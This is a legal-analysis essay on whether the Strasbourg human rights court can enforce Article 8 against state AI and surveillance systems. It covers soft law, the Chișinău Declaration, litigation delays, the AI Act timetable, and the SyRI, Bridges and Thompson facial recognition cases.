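Scholars who defend the ruling argue that soft law made an existing duty concrete rather than creating a new one. The Court had held since the 1990s that a state can violate Article 8 by failing to protect people from serious pollution. The judges needed some way to tell whether Switzerland had done enough about climate change, and they used aims that governments had endorsed instead of inventing their own, which on this account limits what judges can do.

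Eicke answered that the pollution cases usually concerned an identified source near the applicant's home. Climate change has countless sources and affects everyone, so in his view there was no existing duty that the agreements could make more specific. The two sides disagree more about how far Article 8 already extended than about soft law.

The same distinction applies to AI. The Court has long held that Article 8 requires safeguards for police databases, so a standard on explaining risk scores would add detail to a duty states already have. The Court has not held that states must regulate how an employer's software ranks job applicants. If judges relied on an AI treaty to create that duty, the objection that states had not consented to it would be much stronger.

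Judges may take different positions in different fields. Pavli voted with the majority in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, as did Bårdsen and Guyomar, but two years later he objected to a much more limited use of data protection law.

### From the letter of nine leaders to Chișinău

In an open letter published on 22 May 2025, the leaders of nine countries asked whether the Court had in some cases "extended the scope of the Convention too far". Denmark and Italy initiated the letter, and Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them. The leaders complained that the Court's interpretation had limited their ability to make political decisions in their own democracies.

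The leaders' specific demands were all about migration, although their criticism reads like a general attack on the living instrument doctrine. They wanted more freedom to expel foreign criminals, to keep track of those they could not expel, and to respond when hostile states send migrants across their borders. Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Strasbourg* (2025) identified discretion over expulsions as the core demand. The leaders did not mention AI or data protection.

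Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, answered that the Court was "not an external body" and that any reflection should go through the proper institutions, according to the Council of Europe's *Alain Berset on the joint letter*. In December 2025 the 46 member states agreed to draft a political declaration, and on the same day 27 of them signed a separate, tougher statement. The Court had no part in drafting the declaration, according to the barrister David Blundell in Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration*.

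The Committee of Ministers adopted the Chișinău Declaration by consensus on 15 May 2026, at its annual session in Moldova's capital. EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation* reproduces the text. Of the declaration's 58 paragraphs, 32 are about migration, and none mentions AI.

The ministers largely restated existing doctrine on interpretation. They affirmed that the Court "authoritatively interprets the Convention" in accordance with international law, and that the Convention is a living instrument that can meet "novel challenges". They stressed the margin of appreciation and reaffirmed every state's unconditional obligation to abide by final judgments against it, which for Switzerland include *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The text contains no instruction for judges to stop using outside instruments.

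An earlier draft would have gone further by making the development of Convention rights a subject of political dialogue between states and the Court. Negotiators dropped that provision, Lina Sophie Möller reports in Verfassungsblog's *Crossing a Line in Plain Sight* (2026). She still thinks governments overstepped, because earlier declarations dealt with how the Court works, while this one sets out what particular rights mean.

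Thym sees the Declaration as an attempt to use the living instrument doctrine to argue that present-day conditions can justify narrower rights for migrants as well as broader ones. He expects any change to be modest and stresses that the Court still makes the final decision.

Governments defending an AI system may still make use of the ministers' reminder, in a paragraph on expelling foreigners, that national authorities have a wide margin of appreciation in matters of national security. Möller points out on Verfassungsblog that the draft cited a Russian case for this, but that the Court in that case immediately qualified the statement and went on to find a violation.

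### The Declaration as soft law

The Declaration is itself a non-binding text about the meaning of the Convention, and lawyers disagree about how judges should treat it. Blundell argues in Solicitors Journal that it is not interpretive material under the Vienna Convention, and is at most evidence of a European consensus on where the public interest lies. BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* predicts that governments will cite it in their cases before the Court.

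Professor André de Hoogh gave the Declaration more weight in a comment on Möller's article. Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning. He argued that because all 46 parties adopted the Declaration, the Court must consider it but need not follow it. Möller replied on Verfassungsblog that human rights treaties are special. She quoted a former judge, Robert Spano, who had fundamentally distinguished states agreeing to expand a right from states agreeing to restrict one.

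Governments will find it hard to argue that judges should follow a non-binding declaration on migration but ignore non-binding guidelines on AI. But they can draw one distinction from De Hoogh's argument, because every party to the European Convention adopted the Declaration, while the facial recognition guidelines that the Court cited in *Glukhin* came from a committee under Convention 108.

The Framework Convention is somewhere between the two. The Committee of Ministers, on which all 46 states sit, adopted its text, but as a new treaty that each state could join or decline rather than as an agreement about what Article 8 means.

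### The objection applied to the AI treaty

The argument from consent is strongest for the Framework Convention. Only the EU has ratified it, so no state that a person can sue in Strasbourg has accepted the treaty in its own name. Several of these states have signed it, which shows political support, but signing does not bind a state to a treaty that still needs ratification.

Even if more states ratified the Framework Convention, it would still contain no error rate or deadline for judges to apply. Switzerland had at least set itself a numerical target for 2020, which the judges could compare with what it had achieved. If a judge held that the teacher's risk score had to be right nine times out of ten, the judge would be choosing a figure that no government had agreed to.

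The treaty's treatment of private companies raises a further difficulty, because the negotiators deliberately kept the option of "other appropriate measures" for them. Suppose a supermarket chain uses facial recognition to keep out suspected shoplifters and turns the teacher away by mistake. She cannot sue the chain in Strasbourg, but she can argue that her state breached a positive obligation by failing to regulate it. If the Court required the chain to document its system as Article 14 requires of public authorities, it would remove that option, and Eicke's objection about the Paris Agreement would apply almost unchanged.

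The majority's approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen* suggests a compromise. The Court could require the government to do something effective about false matches but let it choose between a statute, a licensing scheme and a regulator's code. This would respect the treaty, which requires states to deal with private companies but lets them choose how.

### What counts as common ground

Defenders of borrowing can reply that ratification was never the Court's test. It looks for common ground among states in a precise area, and governments may have accepted a standard in one text while staying out of another. The strength of this reply depends on the standard:

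| Standard | Where states have accepted it | Objection from consent |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an automated decision to the person affected | Convention 108+ and, for some high-risk systems, the AI Act | Weak for most states |
| Testing a system's accuracy | AI Act for high-risk systems; "as appropriate" in the Framework Convention | Stronger outside the EU |
| Applying AI duties to private companies | AI Act; optional in the Framework Convention | Strong outside the EU |
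| Independent approval before any police use | No general rule in these treaties or the AI Act | Strong everywhere |

The teacher is in a good position on the first of these because most member states have ratified Convention 108+, which gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind a result. A government that had ratified it could not plausibly claim to be surprised by a duty to explain her score. On the last standard, she would do better to rely on *Big Brother Watch*.

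The AI Act is harder to assess as evidence of a European consensus. It binds 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, a clear majority, but those 27 share a single law that they negotiated together as EU members. The other 19 include Switzerland, which never joined the EU, and the United Kingdom, which left it. If judges treated the Act as a European consensus, these 19 states would have to follow rules made by an organisation they do not belong to.

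The Court could reduce this problem by examining the law of those 19 states before relying on the Act. It did something similar in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where it carried out its own broader survey because two existing studies of whether associations could sue covered only EU countries.

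## The view that AI needs regulators because judgments come late

The fourth view of indirect enforcement is that its main problem is delay. A human rights court acts only after someone has suffered an interference with their rights, sued in national courts and lost. It then decides that one case and leaves the state to change its own law. Even if the judges accepted every AI standard the teacher relied on, she might win only after the police had replaced the software that scored her. People who hold this view want specialised authorities to control AI systems before anyone uses them.

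Judge Bårdsen, who expects the Strasbourg Court to apply old rights to AI, accepts part of this argument. He wrote on Verfassungsblog that "Convention cases will not preface the development of AI" and will reach the Court only after states have applied their own AI rules. The Court can order interim measures while a case is pending, but normally only when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, such as deportation to a country that tortures prisoners, so a risk score would seldom qualify.

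### Five surveillance cases

The surveillance judgments show how long the whole process takes, including the time a state needs to comply:

| Case | What the state did | Application | Judgment | Compliance by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* | Gave its security service direct access to phone networks; Zakharov first sued in 2003 | 2006 | December 2015 | No record of compliance; Russia left the Convention in 2022 |
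| *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* | Ran secret surveillance and data retention without adequate safeguards | 2012 | January 2022 | Incomplete; under supervision |
| *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* | Intercepted communications in bulk under a law of 2000, as Snowden revealed in 2013 | 2013 | May 2021 | Yes; supervision ended in December 2024 |
| *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* | Let a minister authorise secret surveillance, under powers dating from 2011 | 2014 | January 2016 | Incomplete; under supervision in July 2026 |
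| *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* | Refused in July 2021 to say whether it had gathered intelligence on the applicants | September 2022 | April 2026 | Too early to tell |

Three of the five cases took more than seven years from application to judgment. If someone had complained about ChatGPT on the day of its release, 30 November 2022, and the case took as long as *Big Brother Watch*, the judgment would come in August 2030.

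By the time a court rules, the law may have changed as well as the technology. In *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom*, campaign groups complained in 2000 about interception under a 1985 Act. According to the Committee of Ministers' *Case of Liberty and Others against the United Kingdom* (2011), the Court gave judgment in July 2008. It found fault with the interception rules, but Parliament had already replaced the Act. The new law was at issue in *Big Brother Watch*, and Parliament had replaced that too by the time the Grand Chamber found fault with it in 2021.

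*Szabó and Vissy* went much faster. Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy, who worked for an organisation critical of the Hungarian government, complained that an anti-terrorism police unit could secretly search homes, open post and record communications with only the justice minister's permission. The Court held unanimously that this violated Article 8, because the law could apply to almost anyone and a politician's approval was no substitute for independent control. The judgment came less than two years after the application, but Hungary had still not fully complied ten years later, a problem that a faster court would not have solved.

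### National courts first

Part of the delay before a judgment comes from the rule that applicants must first exhaust domestic remedies. Article 35 of the European Convention imposes this rule so that states can correct their own violations before an international court hears the case. Applicants need to try only remedies that relate to their complaint, are available in practice and have a reasonable prospect of success.

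Kanev completed this stage in about a year. He lost in the Sofia City Administrative Court in November 2021 and in the Supreme Administrative Court in July 2022. The government still argued that he had applied to the European Court of Human Rights too early, because he was also challenging the State Agency for National Security's secrecy rule and, later, its refusal of a second request. The Court rejected this argument in *Case of Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026). A person can repeat such a request indefinitely, so a duty to challenge every new refusal could have permanently prevented him from applying to the Court.

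Applicants who skip an effective remedy can lose many years. France's Intelligence Act of 2015 allows the security services to run algorithms on communications data to detect possible terrorist threats. An association of court reporters, along with other journalists and lawyers, challenged the Act directly at the European Court of Human Rights. About nine years later, the Court declared their applications inadmissible because they could have sought a remedy in France first. They could have asked France's intelligence oversight commission to check whether anyone was watching them unlawfully, and then gone to the Conseil d'État, where specialised judges can examine secret files. The Court therefore did not decide whether the Act complied with Article 8, which would have been an early ruling on automated surveillance.

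Most applications fail at this stage, for this or another reason. In 2025 the Court dealt with 648 applications against Bulgaria and declared 505 of them inadmissible or struck them out, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Press country profile* (2026).

An applicant can also win and still lose money. Kanev and his association asked for €1,000 each in damages and €7,161.80 in costs. The European Court of Human Rights awarded no damages, because it found no evidence of tangible harm and considered a change in Bulgaria's system the most suitable redress. It awarded €205.56 in costs, for postage and part of the expense of the Bulgarian proceedings. It refused €6,900 for 69 hours of legal work, because the association had not shown that it had paid its lawyer or owed her anything. Someone challenging an AI system might also have to pay a technical expert.

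The Court also cannot choose which systems to examine. The judges may never hear of a dangerous system if the people it affects do not know about it or cannot afford a lawyer.

### Supervision under Article 46

Under Article 46, states must abide by final judgments against them, and the Committee of Ministers supervises their compliance. A Chamber judgment becomes final after three months if nobody asks for the case to go to the Grand Chamber. The UK Government's *Responding to human rights judgments* describes two kinds of measure that a state may have to take besides paying any compensation. *Individual measures* put the applicant, as far as possible, in the position she would have been in without the violation. *General measures* stop the violation from continuing or happening again. If the teacher won, deleting her score would be an individual measure, and a new law on risk scores would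 be a general one.

The government sends the Committee an action plan and reports on its progress. Campaign groups can also send comments, as the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union did in its *Communication under Rule 9.2 of the Rules of the Committee of Ministers* (2022). Cases that reveal complex or structural problems go into an enhanced procedure, in which the Committee may debate them at its quarterly human rights meetings. Once the Committee is satisfied, it closes the case with a final resolution. The Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR judgments* (2026) reported 19 final resolutions from the June 2026 meeting, covering 36 judgments and decisions.

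If a state delays, the Committee first repeats its requests and sets deadlines. It can then adopt an interim resolution, which is a more forceful public demand. In March 2023, it adopted one telling Hungary to act "without further delay" on *Szabó and Vissy* and a related case (Council of Europe, *The Committee of Ministers urges Hungary to align law on secret surveillance*, 2023). A delegation also raised *Szabó and Vissy* with Hungarian officials (Council of Europe, *High-level visit to Hungary on the execution of the European Court's judgments*).

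As a last resort, the Committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to ask the Court to decide whether the state has failed to comply. It did this to Azerbaijan in 2017 and to Türkiye in 2022, both times over people the state had detained for political reasons. The Turkish case concerned the philanthropist Osman Kavala. The Court found that Türkiye had failed to comply, but the case was still on the Committee's agenda in March 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Cases examined at 1553rd meeting (HR) from 9 to 11 March 2026* (2026). Unlike the Luxembourg Court, the Strasbourg Court cannot fine a state for ignoring a judgment.

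The Council of Europe can also expel a member, as it did with Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Expulsion does not cancel earlier judgments, and the March 2026 agenda included several against Russia. *Zakharov* was not among them, and the Committee has no realistic way to make Russia carry out that judgment.

*Szabó and Vissy* was still pending in July 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Table of cases under enhanced supervision of the Committee of Ministers* (2026). The table also lists a newer judgment against Hungary, in favour of Klaudia Csikós, who had no adequate way to challenge alleged surveillance aimed at revealing journalistic sources. Hungary has since changed government, and the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, has announced that the EU's long-running rule-of-law procedure against the country should end by autumn, according to the bne IntelliNews report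 *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026). A new surveillance law would be a more direct test of his government's intentions.

### Bulgaria's unfinished reforms

Bulgaria has been under supervision for even longer. A human rights association and the lawyer Mihail Ekimdzhiev first complained about its surveillance laws in 2000 and won in 2007. The Committee closed that case only in September 2023, noting significant progress, and continued to pursue the remaining defects under the second *Ekimdzhiev* judgment (Committee of Ministers, *Association for European Integration and Human Rights and Ekimdzhiev against Bulgaria*, 2023). Two lawyers and two campaign groups had brought the second case in 2012 (Reuters, *Bulgaria's surveillance laws breach European human rights convention*, 2022).

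The 2022 judgment found fault with almost every stage of Bulgarian surveillance, from the way judges approved requests to the rules on destroying the results. An initial authorisation in a national security case could last up to two years. When the Court decided *Kanev* four years later, it listed four defects in the National Bureau, the body that supervises covert surveillance, which Bulgaria had apparently not corrected:

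- Nothing guaranteed that all its members were independent of the agencies they supervised.
- Some members' qualifications were in doubt.
- The Bureau could not obtain all the relevant material from those agencies.
- It could not order a remedy, such as the destruction of recordings.

The Committee of Ministers reached much the same conclusion in March 2026. The Council of Europe's *Екимджиев и други срещу България* (2026), which contains the Committee's notes and decision, says the legal framework had not changed substantially since December 2022, which the government blamed on political instability. In 2023 the Committee had asked Bulgaria to put enough lawyers on the Bureau and, as far as possible, to avoid security officials who could later return to their old jobs. Bulgaria elected a new five-member Bureau in May 2025. Four of the members appear to have worked for the Agency or for the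 other main body that carries out surveillance, and only one member has a legal qualification. In 2024, before that election, the Bureau made 266 checks and found no unlawful surveillance. In 2023 it had told nine people that the authorities had unlawfully put them under surveillance.

The Committee asked Bulgaria for further information by the end of November 2026, and no reply is publicly known. Meanwhile, the Court is receiving more cases about the same system. It relied on *Ekimdzhiev* in another judgment on covert surveillance, discussed by Strasbourg Observers (2026), and a case brought by an activist and a judge is pending. The CEU Democracy Institute Rule of Law Clinic and Judges for Judges intervened in the pending case, and their *Written Submission on Behalf of the Third-Party Interveners* (2026) accuses Bulgaria of refusing for nearly 20 years to end arbitrary wiretapping. That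 is somewhat too harsh, because the Committee found that Bulgarian judges had become stricter.

### What an AI regulator can do

The Bulgarian record is good evidence that a judgment may not change much by itself. It is weaker evidence for relying on regulators, because the National Bureau is a specialised authority too. A regulator needs independence, expertise and real powers, and the EU's AI Act gives its authorities more powers than the Bureau has:

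| | Strasbourg Court | National authority under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | A victim, or occasionally another state | The authority itself; anyone may send it a complaint |
| When it can act | After the national courts have finished | As soon as it suspects a risk or breach |
| What it can order | Compensation; the state chooses how to change its law | Corrections, restrictions on use or withdrawal of the system |
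| Whom it can act against | The state | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI |
| Where | 46 states | 27 EU states |

Suppliers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to these authorities, so a regulator may learn of a failure before any victim does. If police software had wrongly labelled hundreds of people as violent, the regulator could deal with all their cases at once, while the teacher's lawsuit would directly settle only her own.

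The European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents without any individual having to prove harm. For the most serious breaches, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a police force may face lower fines than a software company, or none.

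The Act provides less control before deployment than supporters of regulation might hope. Most suppliers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Before using such a system, a police force must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. The force must normally notify the authority of the result but does not need its approval. The rules are stricter for live facial recognition in public places, where a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

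### The delayed timetable

The AI Act became law in 2024, but most of its rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026. That summer the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appears among the papers for a June meeting of member states' ambassadors in the Council of the EU's *Állandó Képviselők Bizottsága (Coreper) II. rész, 2026. június 24* (2026). The main dates are now:

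| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; deadline for states to name their authorities |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as policing, border control and public benefits |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

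If a public authority has a high-risk system in place before the new rules start, the supplier and the authority get extra time to comply, until August 2030, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. An application that reached the Court in Strasbourg in December 2026 and took as long as *Kanev* would end in a judgment in July 2030. The regulator might therefore be no quicker than the Court in dealing with the software that scored the teacher.

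Many states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Legislators can delay rules that companies or governments find burdensome, as the EU did in 2026, but not Article 8. It already applies to every AI system a police force uses, though no judgment has yet explained what it requires of these systems.

### Judgments that strengthen regulators

Defenders of litigation reply that judgments help create regulators, such as Bulgaria's National Bureau, and give them powers. But Bulgaria took six years after the first *Ekimdzhiev* judgment to set up the Bureau.

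Britain is a more encouraging example. The Council of Europe's *United Kingdom* describes the changes that led the Committee to close *Big Brother Watch*. Under a "double lock", a minister authorises a bulk interception warrant and a senior judge in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office must approve it. An analyst who wants to search for a particular person must now have someone else confirm that the search is necessary and proportionate.

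Not all of this resulted from the judgment, since parliament introduced the double lock in 2016, five years before the Grand Chamber ruled. The judgment's influence is clearer in a 2024 order that amended the Act to comply with the ruling and gave an existing regulator, the Commissioner, a new power. Analysts now need the Commissioner's approval to search intercepted material for a journalist's confidential files or sources, and to keep what they find.

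Courts can also rule that a government's regulator is too weak. In *Hüttl v. Hungary* (2022), the Strasbourg Court held that an investigation by the data protection authority was not an effective safeguard, because the authority had no direct access to the security services' data. A regulator normally has to work within the powers parliament has given it, but the Court can find that those powers fall short of Article 8. In *Kanev*, it set out five requirements for an adequate supervisor. A government could design an AI authority to meet them without waiting for a judgment against it.

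### National judges can move faster

The other reply is that national courts do not have to wait for the Strasbourg court to rule. In many European states, judges can apply the Convention directly, and some can set aside a statute that conflicts with it. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch law behind SyRI, a system that flagged people for possible benefit fraud, violated Article 8. The ruling came about two years after campaign groups sued, and it ended the use of the system.

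Bulgarian judges have also become stricter without waiting for parliament. They refused about 7 per cent of surveillance requests in 2020 and 17 per cent in 2024, according to Council of Europe notes. The government attributed better judicial control partly to a 2023 Luxembourg Court ruling on the reasons a judge must give. Some of the increase in refusals came from a reorganisation of the courts, which led to more requests being sent to the wrong court. Sofia City Court refused 37 per cent of requests in 2024, while several other courts refused almost none.

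Kanev's case shows how much the outcome depends on which judges hear it. He cited Strasbourg's surveillance judgments to the Supreme Administrative Court, which ruled against him in July 2022, six months after *Ekimdzhiev*. When he challenged the Agency's second refusal, a lower court in Sofia ordered the Agency to explain what danger disclosure would pose. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that part of the ruling in 2024. Kanev then waited almost two years for Strasbourg to decide that such limited review was not an effective safeguard.

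## Whether a court can judge a system it cannot inspect

The Bulgarian courts rejected Kanev's case without seeing whatever the State Agency for National Security held on him. A bolder court could have ordered the Agency to hand over the file, which any judge could have read. With AI, such an order may not be enough, because a judge who obtained the program that scored the teacher might find millions of numbers and still not know why it rated a peaceful demonstrator as violent.

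A system is *opaque* when neither the person affected nor the court can establish why it produced an output. Courts have still ruled on welfare scoring, facial recognition, passenger screening and police data analysis, usually without inspecting the software.

### Hidden use, secret workings and unexplainable outputs

A system can be opaque for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless against another:

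| What nobody outside can establish | Example | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the state uses a system at all | Police will not say how they identified a protester | Infer the use from other facts; accept a complaint without proof; require an independent body that can check |
| How the system works, because the state or the supplier keeps it secret | A company treats its training data as a trade secret | Order disclosure to a judge or regulator; hold the missing evidence against the state |
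| Why the system produced a particular output, because nobody knows | A model trained on millions of records gives a score but no usable reasons | Require tests of its error rates; forbid the technique for some decisions |

The Strasbourg Court has the most experience with the hidden use of such systems. In *Glukhin* it inferred from the surrounding facts that the police had used facial recognition, and in *Kanev* it required an independent body that had access to everything.

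Those methods do not help when the engineers themselves cannot explain an output, because no document contains the explanation. But a laboratory can measure a system's accuracy without understanding how it works. It can show facial recognition software thousands of faces of known people and count the mistakes. A court can learn from the result how often the software is wrong, but not whether it was wrong about the teacher.

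### SyRI: a fraud system nobody could check

The Dutch system SyRI linked records from tax, benefit and other public bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, and the court in The Hague found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. The software gave points for each risk indicator a person matched. If the total passed a threshold, analysts looked at the case and could issue a risk report. The report stayed in a register for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

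The state refused to disclose SyRI's indicators or model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. It described the system as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and gave a few examples, such as someone who had several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time. The campaign groups that sued called it a dragnet based on deep learning. The judges could not tell how the system worked, because the state had given them nothing they could verify. They accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

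The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* announced the ruling in February 2020. The court agreed that the government had a pressing need to fight fraud, but ruled against the law because it was too opaque for anyone to tell whether the interference with privacy was proportionate. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the judges could not rule out that it linked poverty or a migrant background with fraud. An official checked for false positives, but this did not reassure the judges because the way officials made the final selection was also secret.

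The state lost the SyRI case because it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, even though nobody had proved that SyRI discriminated or made mistakes. In practice, this reversed the burden of proof.

The judgment left room for the government to keep the model secret. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" to the lack of legal safeguards to compensate for it. No independent third party reviewed a SyRI project in advance, and the advisory group consisted of bodies with their own interest in catching fraud. If an outside body had been able to examine the model, the state might have won without publishing its indicators. The Strasbourg Court took a similar position on intelligence files six years later in *Kanev*.

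### How data protection principles entered Article 8

The SyRI judgment is also an unusually open example of interpretive import. The claim rested on Article 8, and the judges wrote that they would interpret it on the basis of three principles from EU law:

- **Transparency:** people can find out who is processing their data, why, and with what risks.
- **Purpose limitation:** an authority collects data for a specific purpose and does not use them for an incompatible one.
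- **Data minimisation:** it uses no more data than that purpose requires.

The court decided the case on these principles. It did not rule on whether SyRI broke the specific ban on fully automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it considered the question irrelevant to Article 8.

The judges could easily reach this result because both sides' arguments implied that Article 8's minimum protection included these principles. If a government disputed the point, a court would have to justify it. However, an objection based on lack of consent would have been weak here, because the GDPR already bound the Netherlands.

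The court was more cautious about the Strasbourg judgments on bulk interception. It declined to treat them as direct guidance, because SyRI did not intercept anything, and relied instead on the more general reasoning in *S. and Marper*. Governments will probably quote that passage against lawyers who want to apply the eight interception criteria to AI. The Dutch government did not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed any of this reasoning.

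### Bridges: the police had never checked for bias

The Court of Appeal of England and Wales dealt with information that a supplier kept secret in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in December 2017 and March 2018. One of his complaints was that the force had never found out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities.

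A police officer reviewed 290 alerts, found that 208 were false, and concluded that he had seen no bias. Of the alerts for women, 82 per cent were false, compared with 66 per cent for men. A number of the false matches for women involved two people on the watchlist whose faces had unusually generic features.

The judges replied that his figures could not show whether the system was biased, because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. He would also have needed the sex and ethnicity of everyone who walked past without triggering one. The police had deleted those people's data almost at once to protect their privacy, which also removed the evidence needed to check for discrimination. A separate test would have avoided this problem.

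The supplier, a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC, did not provide enough information for such a check. One of its executives testified that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, answered that nobody could assess the software for bias without those details.

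The court did not have to decide which of them was right. Under their equality duty, British public authorities must consider how a policy could affect people of different races and sexes, and take reasonable steps to get any information they lack. They cannot delegate that duty. The police had never tried to verify, directly or through an independent test, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges found the supplier's confidentiality understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. They also held that having an officer check every match did not excuse them, since people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

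The lower court had dismissed this complaint partly because no evidence showed that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal said that this reasoning was backwards. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, saw *Bridges*, along with rulings in the Netherlands and Canada, as part of a trend in which judges make governments, rather than the public, responsible for testing government algorithms.

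The equality duty comes from a British statute, the Equality Act 2010, rather than from Article 8, so the teacher could not rely on it in Strasbourg. She would need to persuade the judges that Article 8 includes a duty to test the system, and AI standards on risk assessment and accuracy would be her best support for that argument.

### The "who" and "where" tests

Bridges also won under Article 8. The judges found that the force's rules left too much to individual officers in deciding who could be on a watchlist and where the police could put the cameras. The rules allowed a watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean almost anyone, and gave no criteria for choosing a location.

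The Metropolitan Police in London rewrote its own policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, whom the force's cameras had wrongly matched, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that it still gave officers too much freedom. They lost on 21 April 2026. The High Court's judgment, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, applied the same two tests:

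| | South Wales Police in *Bridges* | Metropolitan Police policy of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people, and anyone on whom the police wanted intelligence | At a crime hotspot, five categories, including people suspected of the types of offence common there and people wanted by the courts |
| Where | No criteria | Hotspots for crime or missing people; certain security operations; places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be |

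To identify crime hotspots, the police divide London into hexagonal cells measuring 400 metres from corner to corner. They score each cell by the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused and the number of days on which they occurred, and also take account of neighbouring cells. A cell is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top 25 per cent for the local police command area, so even the safest part of London has hotspots.

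The claimants wanted to show how few places the rule excluded. Martin Utley, a mathematical modeller at University College London, estimated that the police could put cameras in 85 per cent of their district, counting access routes to hotspots. His later estimate, limited to roads and paths, was 62 per cent. The police estimated that 7.6 per cent of London was both in a hotspot and physically usable.

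Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's evidence. In their view, the size of the area did not show whether the rules prevented arbitrary decisions by officers, so a policy covering most of a city could be lawful and one covering a few streets could be unlawful. Each deployment had to meet all the rules on why, who and where, and a senior officer also had to find it proportionate. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that crowds are not a criterion for deployment and that many busy places do not qualify as hotspots.

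The two tests are less closely linked than this suggests. The police accepted that some people on a watchlist, such as those wanted by the courts, need not have any connection to the place where the cameras are. The judges relied on the other rules, including proportionality, to prevent abuse.

In Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, Hannah Slarks points out that the Metropolitan Police had a big advantage over the Welsh force because it could read *Bridges* and see what had troubled the judges. Two of the barristers who acted for the police belong to the chambers that runs the blog, but her observation is fair. Critics of procedural review would draw a more pessimistic lesson from it, because the Welsh force lost for lack of written criteria and the Metropolitan Police won after writing some.

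### A match with the wrong brother

Thompson volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of gangs. On 23 February 2024 he walked past police cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breach of bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest when he refused. Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. A photograph of his passport on his phone helped to establish his identity.

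No court has ruled on whether that stop was lawful. It took place under the old policy, and Thompson withdrew that part of the claim when the police paid him a settlement. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with changing the policy, which no longer lets the police add the victims and associates of people on a watchlist to that list. But the police had decided to review the policy three weeks after they stopped him, two months before he sued.

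The judgment does contain evidence on accuracy. The police commissioned a study from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which finished it in 2023. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, the software produced one false alert for about every 6,000 faces, and the police reported no statistically significant differences by race or gender. After the new policy took effect, the watchlists were longer, averaging 15,537 people, but the police had also raised the score needed for a match. They recorded 12 false alerts from January to 10 October 2025.

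South Wales Police had no comparable study in 2020, and *Bridges* probably explains why a force would now want one. But the lawyers did not show the judges the laboratory's report. Nobody challenged the police's account of it, so the court accepted that account. An average error rate is also of little use in Thompson's case, because a test on strangers does not show how often the software confuses brothers.

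### What the claim left undecided

The claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion. Writing on Inforrm, a media law blog, William Page of Birmingham Law School called their case surprisingly narrow and listed several questions that remain open:

- **Necessity.** The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not consider whether London needs live facial recognition or whether the results justify scanning so many people.
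- **Discrimination.** The claimants did not rely on the equality duty that had won *Bridges*, and the judges said their lawyer had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial bias in choosing locations.
- **Reused watchlists.** Some lists had exactly the same number of names, which suggests that the police used one list in different places. The court treated this as a question about how the police applied the policy.
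- **Fixed cameras.** The police had installed permanent cameras in Croydon, in south London. The judges declined to speculate about where that might lead.

Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the appeal. No decision on it was publicly known by early December 2026.

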